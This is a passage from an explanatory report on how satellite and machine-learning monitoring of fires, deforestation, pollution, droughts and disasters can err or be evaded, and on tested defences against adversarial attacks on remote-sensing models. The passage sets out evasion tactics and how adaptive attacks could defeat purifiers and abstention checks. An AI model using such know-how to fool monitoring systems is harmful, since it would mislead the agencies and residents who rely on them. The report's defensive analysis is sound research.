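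Aqua also contributes to the official count, so its drift may explain part of the rise in Punjab. The drift can't be the only influence on the count, because Aqua passed over Haryana at the same hour and the count there fell by 45%.

### What inspectors found in the fields

Inspectors visit many of the fires that satellites report, but they often find no sign of burning.

| Punjab, season to date | Sites visited | Burning confirmed | Share |
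|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2022 | 21,195 | 7,696 | 36% |
| 21 October 2025 | 347 | 210 | 61% |
| 21 October 2026 | 401 | 168 | 42% |
| 8 November 2026 | 2,998 | 1,310 | 44% |

The two October figures come from The Indian Express' *Punjab stubble-burning paradox* (2026) and the last row from NDTV. Farmers also hide evidence of fires, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the satellites report many fires that never happened. According to The Indian Express' *Playing out in Punjab, cat and mouse game between farmers, govt officials* (2022), teams had 48 hours to reach a site, and by then many farmers had ploughed the ash into the soil. One farmer in Jalandhar district said he kept a tractor ready for this purpose to avoid a fine of 15,000 rupees.

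This is the clearest admission of intent in the case. The deception is aimed at inspectors, since the satellite has already detected the fire. Some inspectors may not be misled at all. A senior agriculture official told the newspaper that teams didn't record fires on ploughed fields to avoid confrontations with farmers, who had at times held them hostage. A low share of confirmed fires therefore can't show how often the satellites are wrong.

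### Patrols after three o'clock

The Indian government now accepts that satellites miss some stubble fires. In October 2026, two ministers told the states to send patrols and flying squads into the fields after 3 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm*. In July, the CAQM had already issued rules for drone flights, which were preferably to take place between 3 pm and 9 pm.

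Drones also help with delays in the satellite data. An official told The New Indian Express that fire detections arrive a day late and burnt-area maps arrive only every 15 days, by which time the farmer has usually tilled the field. In a trial in Patiala district in May, drone video was clear enough to locate fires. By the end of the season, Punjab had 95 drones and 59 low-cost sensors, and Haryana had 20 drones and 79 sensors.

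Drone patrols, unlike satellites, don't follow a public timetable, so farmers can't avoid them just by timing their fires. But 95 drones are few for a state of about 50,000 square kilometres, and the plan was to start with the worst-affected areas. If officials also flew them over randomly chosen villages, they could estimate how many fires the satellites miss. Flights over known hotspots can't provide that estimate because those places aren't typical.

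### Forest clearings that alerts miss

Satellite alerts for deforestation create a similar incentive. Brazil's DETER system, which has guided enforcement in the Amazon since 2004, could at first detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares. Someone who knew the limit could evade detection by clearing several smaller plots instead of one large one. The average clearing in the Amazon became smaller in the following years.

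Smaller clearings don't prove evasion, because enforcement may have stopped the large landowners and left mostly small farmers clearing land. In 2017, the geographer Peter Richards and his colleagues argued that Brazil had encouraged landowners to clear in ways and places its official monitoring system didn't cover by using that system to police forests. After 2008, the official figures fell faster than other measures of forest loss. Like the gap between fire counts and burnt area in Punjab, this difference is stronger evidence that the monitoring missed some activity than that people meant to evade it.

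If landowners did exploit the limit, they misled the people who relied on the alerts. Analysts at Brazil's space institute interpreted the early DETER images, so no neural network was involved. Small clearings went unreported because they were below the system's size limit. A sudden excess of clearings just under that limit would be stronger evidence of intent, particularly if their sizes shifted when the limit changed.

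### Cotton and water at air-quality monitors

Chinese courts have convicted officials of tampering with air-quality monitors. In Xi'an, staff of the local environmental authorities blocked the air inlets of monitoring stations with cotton, which filtered out particles before they reached the sensors. A court sentenced seven people in 2017. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, a group that included the former head of the environmental bureau interfered with six stations about a hundred times, partly by spraying water. A court convicted 16 people in 2018.

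The sensors in these cases worked properly, but the air they measured no longer represented the city's air. As with the forged fire data and greenhouse readings described earlier, the attackers didn't need to know anything about a model. They misled the officials and residents who used the readings.

A similar accusation in Delhi remains unproven. In December 2025, the opposition politician Arvind Kejriwal accused the city government of spraying water near monitors to hide pollution levels. Chief minister Rekha Gupta replied that the city sprayed water wherever pollution was highest, as earlier governments had done. Outlook Business' *Farmers in Punjab & Haryana Shift Stubble Fires to Evenings* reports both statements but no measurements that would settle the dispute.

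A water truck spraying beside an air-quality monitor could be there to lower the reading or simply to reduce pollution, since officials may have placed the monitor in a polluted spot. Each monitor could be compared with another sensor a few hundred metres away, before and after spraying. If only the official monitor's reading dropped, the spraying would be distorting the figure, but this would not prove that anyone intended it.

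### Fabricated images

In March 2026, the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times published an altered satellite image. Such an image can mislead readers, who rarely know how to check one, but it doesn't pass through a mapping service's processing chain. If an analyst copied it into a damage map by hand, it would have misled the analyst before any software was involved.

Readers can sometimes check a suspicious image against one from another satellite. Free Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels, which can show whether a whole district has burned but not whether a single building has lost its roof. Faked small details are therefore harder to expose without commercial images. Records of an image's origin could also help if the reader's software checks them.

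In July 2026, Google launched an image-generation feature in Google Earth and withdrew it within about a day. This was a product decision, not an attempt to deceive, but people use Google Earth as a record of what places look like. A screenshot of an invented scene can look more trustworthy if it comes from the same program as the real images, especially once someone has cropped out any label.

A false image reportedly disrupted a response to a possible disaster in December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England. The image, which was probably made with AI, appeared online and seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge and found it intact. The image misled people, or at least made them doubt that the bridge was safe, and no monitoring model was involved.

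Stopping the trains was reasonable even if the staff suspected a fake. If r is the chance that the damage is real, D the cost of letting a train onto a broken bridge and S the cost of stopping the trains, stopping is the cheaper choice when

r · D > S

If an accident would cost 10,000 times as much as the delay, the operator should stop the trains whenever the chance of real damage is above 1 in 10,000. A fake can therefore cause a delay without convincing anyone, as long as nobody can rule it out quickly. A camera on the bridge or a nearby staff member would shorten the delay more than a better fake-image detector would, unless the detector were almost never wrong.

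The Lancaster picture delayed trains but did not delay a rescue. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a rescue service with one free boat, because sending it to a false address leaves it unavailable for a real call. A false picture can then lead to deaths if the dispatcher believes it, or if it makes the dispatcher distrust real pictures.

### Gradient-based attacks on working systems

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a gradient-based attack on an operational system in environmental monitoring, disaster response or agriculture. The known cases involve simpler methods, such as choosing what time to light a fire, ploughing a field, blocking an air inlet or publishing a false picture, and most required no technical skill.

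A lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since an attack can look like an ordinary error. To confirm one, investigators would need the exact file that the model received and an untouched copy from earlier in the chain. They would then have to show that the difference between the two changed the model's output far more than random noise of the same size would. An agency that keeps only the finished map can't run this test.

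## What wrong predictions have led to, and could lead to

Nobody has confirmed an attack on a working system, so the best evidence of the harm one would do comes from accidental errors. If an attacker caused the same wrong output, officials would presumably make the same decision and people would suffer the same loss. Accidental errors can't show how often an attack would succeed, and they may understate the damage, because an attacker can choose where and when the error occurs.

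### The drought that a model missed

The most complete record of a wrong prediction comes from Malawi. In 2015 its government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an organisation that the African Union founded to help governments prepare for disasters. The payout depended on an index rather than on a count of actual losses. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how much less water a reference crop received than it needed. It converts any shortfall into a number of people affected, and then into the cost of helping them.

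*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical account for the campaign group ActionAid, gives the terms of Malawi's insurance with ARC. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. If the model showed more than 1.39 million people affected and a response cost above $58.58 million, ARC would pay a share of the cost above that level, up to $30 million.

The rains then failed. Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May a committee of government, UN and aid experts estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, about one three-hundredth of that, and ARC made no payout. The model also placed them in two central districts, while the field studies found the worst conditions in the south.

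#### The wrong maize

The error was in a setting that African Risk Capacity (ARC) and the government had agreed on. The setting was for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. ARC (2016) reported that the satellite data agreed with rainfall measured on the ground.

Suppose maize needs 5 mm of water a day but receives only 2.5 mm a day for the first 90 days and the full 5 mm after that. A variety that matures in 90 days gets 225 of the 450 mm it needs, or 50%. A 130-day variety gets 425 of 650 mm, or 65%, because the later rain makes up for some of the early shortage. If the model counts a crop as failed when it gets less than 60% of the water it needs, the same rainfall gives a failed harvest for the first variety and an acceptable one for the second.

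With the setting corrected, the model's estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million. ARC issued an amended policy and announced an $8.1 million payout in November 2016. According to Reeves, the money arrived in January 2017, although Malawi's plan had assumed a payment in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August.

The corrected figure was still less than a third of the official one. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the gap isn't all error. But Reeves points out that the model didn't account for rising food prices or the effects of the previous year's bad harvest, both of which made people hungrier.

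#### What the error cost

The model's error delayed a small amount of help for many people by about eight months. It did not cause the food crisis, and a prompt payout would not have ended it. The government put the cost of its food response at $395 million, and the $8.1 million payout covered about 2% of that. In a reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity (ARC) estimated that the money would help 810,000 people, which is $10 per person. ARC rejects the claim that its insurance failed Malawi and says that the payout filled a gap in the response.

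The field assessment exposed the problem in May, but finding the cause took until autumn. ARC commissioned a household survey to learn what farmers were growing. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. A senior Malawian official told him that ARC had at first refused a review, while ARC says it recognised the discrepancy immediately and never negotiated the amount.

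Nobody attacked this model, but someone who could change its crop setting could presumably have stopped the payout without altering any satellite data. A smaller falsification might have worked better than the real mistake, because the government would have found the resulting figure much harder to dispute than 20,594. If the amended policy kept the old threshold, lowering the estimate by about 30%, from 2 million people to just under 1.39 million, would have cancelled the payout.

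Insurers like such an index because the buyer can't influence it, so a country can't collect more by exaggerating its losses. Falsified data would remove that protection. A review procedure would help catch false data, but it would also let both sides bargain over payouts. Reeves reports that the German government, one of ARC's funders, insisted in November 2016 that the Malawi case not set a precedent for negotiating payouts.

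#### Later droughts

The model's estimates have continued to differ from conditions on the ground. Oxford Policy Management's *Value for money in sovereign drought insurance* reports that poor rainfall data in 2021 led to large discrepancies in several countries. That error was in the input, so it resembles an attack on the data more closely than the error in the maize setting does.

Such disputes seem to delay payouts by weeks or months. In *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024) examined 16 drought payouts and found a median of 116 days between the end of the season and the payment. The median was 68 days without the countries where the model had not matched reality. The 48-day difference is only a rough measure of the delay, because those countries may also have been slower for other reasons.

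When aid is delayed, hungry people sell what they own, and they don't get it back when the payment arrives. In three of the four responses that Ward and colleagues examined in detail, aid came too late to prevent measures such as selling livestock. African Risk Capacity (2025) has since agreed to adopt a standard, faster procedure for cases where the model's results don't match actual conditions.

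Help can arrive late even when the output is correct. Malawi received $14.2 million for the 2021–22 drought, but Charlot and Mwamlima (2024), in *2022 Payout Process Evaluation in Malawi*, found that deliveries generally ran two to four weeks late. The government also gave maize to 329,347 households instead of the planned 67,207, and shortened the help by two months in the districts it had originally chosen. Malawi received another $11.2 million in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*. These two payouts show that the 2016 failure did not happen every season.

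### When a small change cancels a warning

When a payout depends on whether a number crosses a threshold, a modest error in that number can eliminate the whole payout. Flood warnings often work the same way, because an official either issues one or doesn't.

Suppose that missing a flood costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and that a correct warning costs nothing. If p is the probability of a flood, warning is the cheaper choice when

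20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 5%

Now suppose that the true probability is 30% and an attacker lowers the forecast to 4%. The official follows the rule and stays silent. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit, the expected cost of a warning was 0.7 units and the expected cost of silence is 6, so the attack adds 5.3 units on average. Other falsifications have quite different effects:

| True probability | Falsified forecast | Effect on the decision | Expected extra cost |
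|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | cancels the warning | 5.3 |
| 30% | 10% | none | 0 |
| 6% | 4% | cancels the warning | 0.26 |
| 2% | 6% | causes a needless warning | 0.58 |

Cutting the forecast probability of a flood from 30% to 10% does no harm, because 10% is still above the warning threshold. Cutting it from 6% to 4% cancels the warning, but the expected harm is small because a flood was unlikely anyway. To do serious damage, an attacker has to hide a probable flood. That takes a large change to the forecast, and forecasters are most likely to question large changes.

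The calculation leaves out how false alarms change people's behaviour. Residents who have evacuated twice for nothing may stay at home the third time, so repeated small attacks could do more harm than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the official acts on one number, whereas forecasters usually compare several models and river gauges.

On 6 February 2023, Google's Android alert system, which detects shaking through the motion sensors in phones, estimated the magnitude of the first earthquake in southern Turkey at 4.5 to 4.9, when it was actually 7.8. The system used thresholds based on this estimate to decide which alert people received. Google later acknowledged that it had sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. It is unknown how many people died because of the error, since the warning would have given them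 about half a minute at most to act. An attacker who lowered the estimate would have suppressed the same warnings, but falsifying readings from thousands of phones would be a very different task from altering a satellite image.

### Cash for the houses that a map marks as damaged

The American charity GiveDirectly uses satellite damage maps to decide where to send money. After hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, it planned payments of $1,000 to nearly 1,000 households in North Carolina and Florida (Associated Press, 2024). A Google tool located storm damage, and the charity combined the tool's maps with poverty data. According to CBS News, eligible people in the chosen areas received a message through an app for managing food benefits.

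The main advantage of remote targeting is speed. In 2017, GiveDirectly took seven months to find and pay 6,363 households after two hurricanes. In 2022, it delivered $3.3 million to 4,748 households in Puerto Rico and Florida within weeks, without enrolling anyone in person. GiveDirectly reports that it used remote targeting again in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, giving families about $650 each.

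Much less is known about the errors. Google's tool, Skai, learns from a couple of hundred buildings that people label by hand after each disaster. In *Hurricane Ian Destroyed Their Homes. Algorithms Sent Them Money*, Stokel-Walker cites a 2020 workshop paper that claimed 85% to 98% agreement with human experts. As with flood maps, if a storm damaged only a small share of buildings, the tool could miss many of the damaged ones and still have high overall agreement.

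No one seems to have published a count of the damaged households that these maps left out. A family in a neighbourhood that the map wrongly shows as intact receives no message and has no particular reason to suspect a mistake. The app may exclude more people than the map does, since someone who doesn't use it gets nothing however accurate the map is. Families who miss out on the $1,000 from this one charity could still qualify for other aid.

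Presumably, an attacker who falsified the damage map would mainly move money from one neighbourhood to another. If the charity has enough money for 1,000 households, adding 200 undamaged ones to the list removes 200 others. Ordinary mistakes about single houses partly cancel out when the charity selects whole areas, but an attacker could make all the errors in one area go in the same direction. Stealing the money would be harder because the thief would also need eligible accounts in the app.

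GiveDirectly chose 53 communities in Nigeria's Kogi State to receive money before the floods of October 2024, and all of them flooded, according to the charity's account of its flood forecasting. This is good evidence that the money went to places that flooded, but it doesn't show how many flooded communities the forecast missed. The charity had also picked some of the most exposed land in the state, where a list of places flooded in earlier years might have worked as well as the forecast.

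There seems to be no documented case of a wrong satellite map sending rescuers to the wrong place. Poor records may explain this as much as accurate maps do, since rescue services also act on calls and reports from the ground, and few record which source led to which decision.

### A deforestation record and a farmer's loan

Missed events leave people without help, and false detections can penalise people who have done nothing wrong. The largest current dispute of this kind is in Brazil, where the government wants banks to check satellite records before they lend to farmers at subsidised rates.

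The records come from PRODES, a programme in which Brazil's space institute INPE maps the clearing of native vegetation. An alert alone has not normally been enough to stop a loan. The law forbade rural credit only after an environmental agency had formally embargoed the land, according to Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026). Between 2019 and 2025, about 15% of public rural credit, or R$92.4 billion, went to properties with alerts for clearing or degraded vegetation. Much of this lending may have been lawful, because Brazilian farmers can get permits to clear land.

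The new rule removes the step in between by requiring banks to check whether anyone has cleared native vegetation on a property since 31 July 2019, and requiring the owner of a flagged property to show that the clearing was legal. The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, but the National Monetary Council postponed it six weeks later, according to Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026). It will now apply to the largest properties from January 2027 and the smallest from January 2028.

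The environment ministry makes the list of flagged properties by laying the PRODES map over the boundaries in a national land register. It flags properties with more than 6.25 hectares of clearing in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetlands, or 2 elsewhere, according to Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026). The ministry says an overlap alone does not imply an offence.

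#### Disputed alerts

In some of the alerts that farmers' organisations object to, the satellite record of clearing is correct but the conclusion that it was illegal is wrong. AIBA's *Novas Regras do Crédito Rural com Base no PRODES/INPE* (2026), a notice from a farmers' association in Bahia, warned members that banks could automatically block credit even where the clearing was legal. A more accurate map would not solve this, because it would not show whether the clearing had a permit.

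In other cases the record itself may be wrong. DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy, reports complaints about alerts triggered by cleaning up pasture, removing an orchard or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. It also counted 5.4 million PRODES reports on rural properties up to October 2025, but this is the total number of detections, correct or not. The farm confederation CNA mentions false positives and late updates in its *Acesso ao Crédito Rural por restrição PRODES* (2026). Both organisations are campaigning against the rule, and there seems to be no independent count of farmers who lost a loan because of an error.

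An owner or a bank can contest an alert by submitting a technical report, according to the vegetable-oil industry association ABIOVE. If the owner can't satisfy the requirements, the loan may lose its subsidised interest rate. In a hypothetical case, a single wrong polygon might raise the rate on a R$500,000 loan by 5 percentage points, which would cost the owner an extra R$25,000 a year.

A farmer who gets the money after planting time may lose the season, which could cost more than the interest. The CNA has challenged the rule in the Supreme Court, partly because it sets no deadline for reviewing an owner's evidence. The environment ministry replies that the data are public and that owners can ask for a review, according to Brasil 247's *Agronegócio recorre ao STF contra bloqueio de crédito rural para quem desmatar*. Both can be right, since a review is of limited use if the result comes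 too late for planting.

Brazil's national development bank, BNDES, already refuses loans based on satellite alerts from the research network MapBiomas. According to TNOnline's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras*, the bank had 5,592 alerts among 551,700 applications (about 1%) from February 2023 to April 2026, and turned down more than R$1.1 billion in loans, or roughly R$200,000 per alert. The bank's figures don't include how many alerts were wrong.

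#### What a hidden clearing would be worth

The postponement of the rural credit rule suggests who would gain from a missed clearing. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Wisentainer, 2026) identified farms in the state of Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit which banks could have refused under the rule. Satellites had detected the clearings on these farms, but an owner who kept a clearing out of the record would presumably get the same benefit once the rule applies.

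Changing the land register is probably an easier way to get a property off the list than fooling an AI model. INPE's analysts interpret the PRODES images by eye, as they did the early DETER images. Registration is compulsory for every rural property (Banco Central do Brasil, 2025), but owners enter the boundaries themselves. If an owner redraws a boundary so that the cleared patch lies outside it, the property comes off the list even though the satellite map is still correct.

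### One per cent of the forest

False positives do the most damage to a map when the thing it looks for is rare. Imagine a forest map with a million pixels, of which 5,000 are truly cleared. Suppose that a model finds all 5,000 but also flags 1% of the other 995,000 by mistake:

5,000 + 0.01 × 995,000 = 14,950

Although the model classifies 99% of all pixels correctly, the map shows about three times as much clearing as really occurred, and only one in three flagged pixels is correct. If an agency sent a fine for every flagged pixel, two out of three fines would be unjustified.

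An attack could make this much worse. The lowest rate of false change in the dryland experiments described earlier was 3.9%, which includes ordinary errors. At that rate, this forest map would show 38,805 false pixels of change on top of the 5,000 real ones.

A program can easily remove scattered false pixels, because real clearings form patches. Ignoring patches below a minimum area also helps, but an attacker who knows the minimum knows how much to forge. Brazil's minimum in the Amazon is 6.25 hectares, or about 70 Landsat pixels, so someone who wanted to get a neighbour's property flagged would have to add one false patch of that size.

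Invented clearings are also much easier to find afterwards than hidden ones. If inspectors visit 300 flagged pixels at random, about 200 will turn out to be intact forest, and the problem is obvious. Now suppose that an attacker has hidden all 5,000 clearings and the map shows none. Only one pixel in 200 is wrong, so a random check of 300 pixels would find one or two clearings on average, and has a 22% chance of finding none:

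(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

An agency that inspects only the sites flagged on its map will not find those the map leaves out. India's official count of stubble fires, for example, missed fires lit between satellite passes, so inspectors had no location to visit.

### Satellite checks on European farm payments

The EU pays farmers by the hectare and has to confirm that they use the land as they claim. Inspectors used to check a sample of about 5% of applicants. Since 2023, member states have had to run an area monitoring system, which uses Sentinel satellite images to track all the fields covered by these payments. Software looks for signs of activity such as ploughing or mowing.

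Results can be wrong without any attack. Cloud may hide a meadow in the days after mowing, and the grass may have grown back by the next clear image. Narrow fields can also cause errors, because pixels that cross their edges mix the field with its neighbours. A strip 30 metres wide and 100 metres long can contain 30 whole Sentinel-2 pixels if they line up with its edges, but only 18 if the pixel grid is off by half a pixel in both directions.

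These errors are easier to correct than those in Malawi because the authorities can question a claim before they pay it. They can ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph, and the farmer can usually correct the claim without a penalty. There seems to be no public count of farmers who lost money because of an uncorrected error in the satellite result.

A farmer who wants to cheat would probably find it more practical to use a false photograph than to alter a satellite image. An attack on the system itself is a larger risk because of its scale. A faulty sample check affects a few farms, while one faulty model could produce the same error in every field of a region. This might delay thousands of payments at once, although so many complaints would also make the fault hard to overlook.

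### How the uses compare

The table shows how quickly an error in each use would cause harm and who might stop it. The entries are judgements based on the cases above rather than measurements.

| Use | Time until harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss | Who might catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster warnings | seconds to days | no, if people die | residents | forecasters and people on the spot, if they have time |
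| Cash after a storm | days to weeks | mostly, with a later payment | poor households that the map missed | hardly anyone, unless people can apply for themselves |
| Drought insurance | months | partly, but not livestock already sold | people short of food | field surveys |
| Rural credit, false alert | weeks to months | yes, but a season may pass | the farmer | the farmer and the bank |
| Rural credit, missed clearing | years | hardly, since forest regrows slowly | the public | hardly anyone |
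| EU farm payments | months | usually, before payment | the farmer or the taxpayer | the farmer and the paying agency |

Missed warnings are the worst outcome because no later payment can make up for a death. They are also hard to cause, since the attacker has to hide a probable event from forecasters who use several sources. Errors about money are less severe, but they can last for months. In Malawi, the delay continued long after everyone knew the figure was wrong.

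Whether anyone catches an error depends largely on whom it harms. A farmer whose loan is wrongly blocked has good reason to complain and usually knows what is on the land. An owner whose illegal clearing is missing from the map will keep quiet, and so will someone who receives a payment by mistake. A person who attacks such a system for profit wants errors like these last two, so complaints will expose few of them. To find them, agencies would have to make random visits to places where the map shows nothing wrong.

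## Tests of defences, and what the rules require

Random field visits can reveal a hidden error, but often only after officials have acted on the map. Researchers have tried to prevent such errors by training models on attacked images, cleaning images before the model receives them, and letting the model decline to answer. These defences often do well against the attacks their designers chose, but few of the tests covered an attacker who knows about the defence and plans around it, as a real attacker may.

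### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. It first searches for the most damaging change allowed to each image, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℒ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner search is usually projected gradient descent, the same method attackers use. The program must repeat the search throughout training because each adjustment gives the model new weak points. With five attack steps per adjustment, the program computes about six times as many gradients as in ordinary training.

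Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, tested adversarial training on crops in a hyperspectral scene of California's Salinas Valley. They trained six networks both ways and attacked them with 50 gradient steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Network | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
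|---|---|---|---|---|
| DilatedFCN | 96.7 | 96.2 | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| SSFCN | 94.5 | 94.6 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| SpaFCN | 97.3 | 97.5 | 58.2 | 69.3 |
| SACNet | 95.2 | 96.9 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| RCCA | 99.3 | 99.5 | 46.8 | 65.0 |
| S³ANet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.3 | 89.2 |

Adversarial training helped every network and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered data. Such a small loss would be unusual for photographs. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), adversarially trained models correctly classified 50% to 84% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with about 94% for an undefended reference model. The loss was still substantial between models of the same design.

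The Salinas result may therefore be too good. Without adversarial training, S³ANet was still 76% accurate under attack, although a strong white-box attack usually brings an undefended network's accuracy close to zero. Its design may protect it, or the attack may have been too weak. Zhang and colleagues did not have enough graphics memory to run AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, on Salinas, but they did run it on a scene of Houston. On that scene, a refined version of adversarial training raised accuracy from 34% to 52% under the 50-step attack, but only from 28% to 32% under AutoAttack.

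The usual trade-off did appear on Salinas with another network, ResNet-18. One training scheme gave 99.6% accuracy on unaltered data and 62.9% under attack, while plain adversarial training gave 87.2% and 86.4%. If every error costs the same, the second model is better only when attackers alter more than about 35% of the data:

12.45 (1 − q) = 23.50 q, so q ≈ 0.35

Here q is the attacked share, and the other numbers are the differences in accuracy. If attackers altered 1% of the data, an error on attacked data would have to be about 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify using the second model. That is conceivable for a flood warning but unlikely for a routine crop map.

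Overall accuracy also did not show how the errors were distributed. After adversarial training, most of the misclassified crops in Salinas were assigned to a single class of grapevines. A crop map with that fault would exaggerate the area of vineyards. The errors were spread more evenly in two sets of ordinary optical images, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration in Salinas to the many closely related bands of hyperspectral data.

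### Maps that seemed robust

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, became suspicious when several supposedly robust segmentation models performed about as well as ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. They attacked 22 such models with ten methods and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table shows the results for one network, PSPNet, on street scenes.

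| Training images | Pixel accuracy, unaltered | Pixel accuracy, attacked | IoU, unaltered | IoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 93.1% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| Half attacked | 91.8% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| All attacked | 83.3% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

The model trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images had no real protection. Training only on attacked images helped, but it more than halved the mean IoU on clean images.

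The gap between 69.8% accuracy and 20.3% IoU in the last row partly reflects object size. Halmosi and colleagues found that some models still identified large objects under attack but missed small ones. On a flood map, such a model would still show the main river but miss a flooded street. No single attack worked best against every model, so withstanding one attack is weak evidence that a defence works. These tests used photographs, and a similar re-test of defended satellite models would be more useful than another new defence.

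### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the model alone and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. An agency could add it to a system it already uses. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, present a method called UAD-RS, which first drowns the perturbation in random noise r:

x′ = √ᾱ · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ) · r

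A smaller ᾱ means more noise. A diffusion model trained on normal aerial images then removes the noise in steps, ideally along with the perturbation. There must be enough noise that the perturbation doesn't survive, but not so much that the details of the landscape are lost.

Without an attack, a ResNet-18 classifier labelled 96% of the UCM aerial images correctly. Seven kinds of attack cut this to between 0% and 36%, and purification raised it to between 49% and 80%. Yu and colleagues describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the perturbation, but they used 100 attacked images to choose the noise level, and an agency facing a new attack would not have such images. Purifying one image can also take 120 passes through the diffusion model, which is a lot of computation for a service that maps the whole world.

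None of the seven attacks took the purifier into account. Five used the gradient of the classifier alone, and two came from substitute models. An attacker who knows about the purifier D would instead look for a change that maximises

average over r of ℒ(f(D(x + δ, r)), y)

The random noise makes this harder but probably not impossible, since Imgrund and colleagues overcame the same obstacle in their attack on GenCast. Someone should try their approach on UAD-RS before an agency relies on that defence.

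#### Removing an adversarial cloud

Sun, Fu and colleagues presented both the cloud-like attack on detectors of prominent objects, mentioned earlier, and a defence against it in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*. They trained a network called DefenseNet to turn attacked cloudy images back into clear ones. They also built a second version around FFA-Net, an existing network for removing haze. The table gives the detector's F-measure, a score from 0 to 1, which was 0.90 on clear images.

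| Input | No defence | JPEG compression | DefenseNet | Version with FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| PGD attack | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| VMI-FGSM attack | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

DefenseNet almost cancelled the adversarial cloud, the attack it was trained on. Its results against unfamiliar attacks varied widely, and it slightly harmed images with ordinary cloud. The version with FFA-Net avoided that harm and worked better against unfamiliar attacks.

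Sun and colleagues call the result on the adversarial cloud a white-box defence, but they mean that DefenseNet had been trained on that attack. All the attacks in the table targeted the detector without accounting for DefenseNet. Like UAD-RS, DefenseNet has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

In disaster work, there is also a risk that a purification network that has learned what normal landscapes look like might treat a rare event as damage to the image and remove it. Researchers could test for this by running the purifier on unaltered images of real floods and counting how many water pixels disappear.

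### Letting the model decline to answer

A model that can't produce a reliable map could at least pass the image to a person. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, built a system to do this for burn scars, floods and landslides. It checks whether the landscape is unusual compared with the pretraining data, whether the model's internal features are unusual, and how much several versions of the model disagree. A small decision tree then uses these results to accept or reject the map.

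A map counted as a failure if its F-score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The table shows how many accepted maps failed when the system accepted only the 50% or 75% it rated most reliable. It compares SHRUG-FM with the best single warning signal in each case.

| Task | All maps | Half kept, best single signal | Half kept, SHRUG-FM | Three quarters kept, best single signal | Three quarters kept, SHRUG-FM |
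|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 20.3% | 22.3% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| Landslides | 53% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

Abstention clearly helps with fires and floods, but combining the signals helps much less than Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest. At these two settings, only the burn-scar result with half the maps kept is clearly better than a single signal. The landslide test had just 68 images, too few to establish much. Abstention also creates work. At five minutes per image, checking half of the 1,936 flood images in the test would take an analyst about 81 hours.

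The study did not include an attacker. An attacker could make the map wrong while keeping the warning signals normal, or make harmless images look suspicious so that analysts are busy with them when a real flood arrives.

#### Confident and wrong

Abstention based on a model's confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of 16 pretrained models under simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Average classification accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered the entire image. The models nevertheless stayed confident, and rejecting the least confident tenth of their answers then brought almost no improvement.

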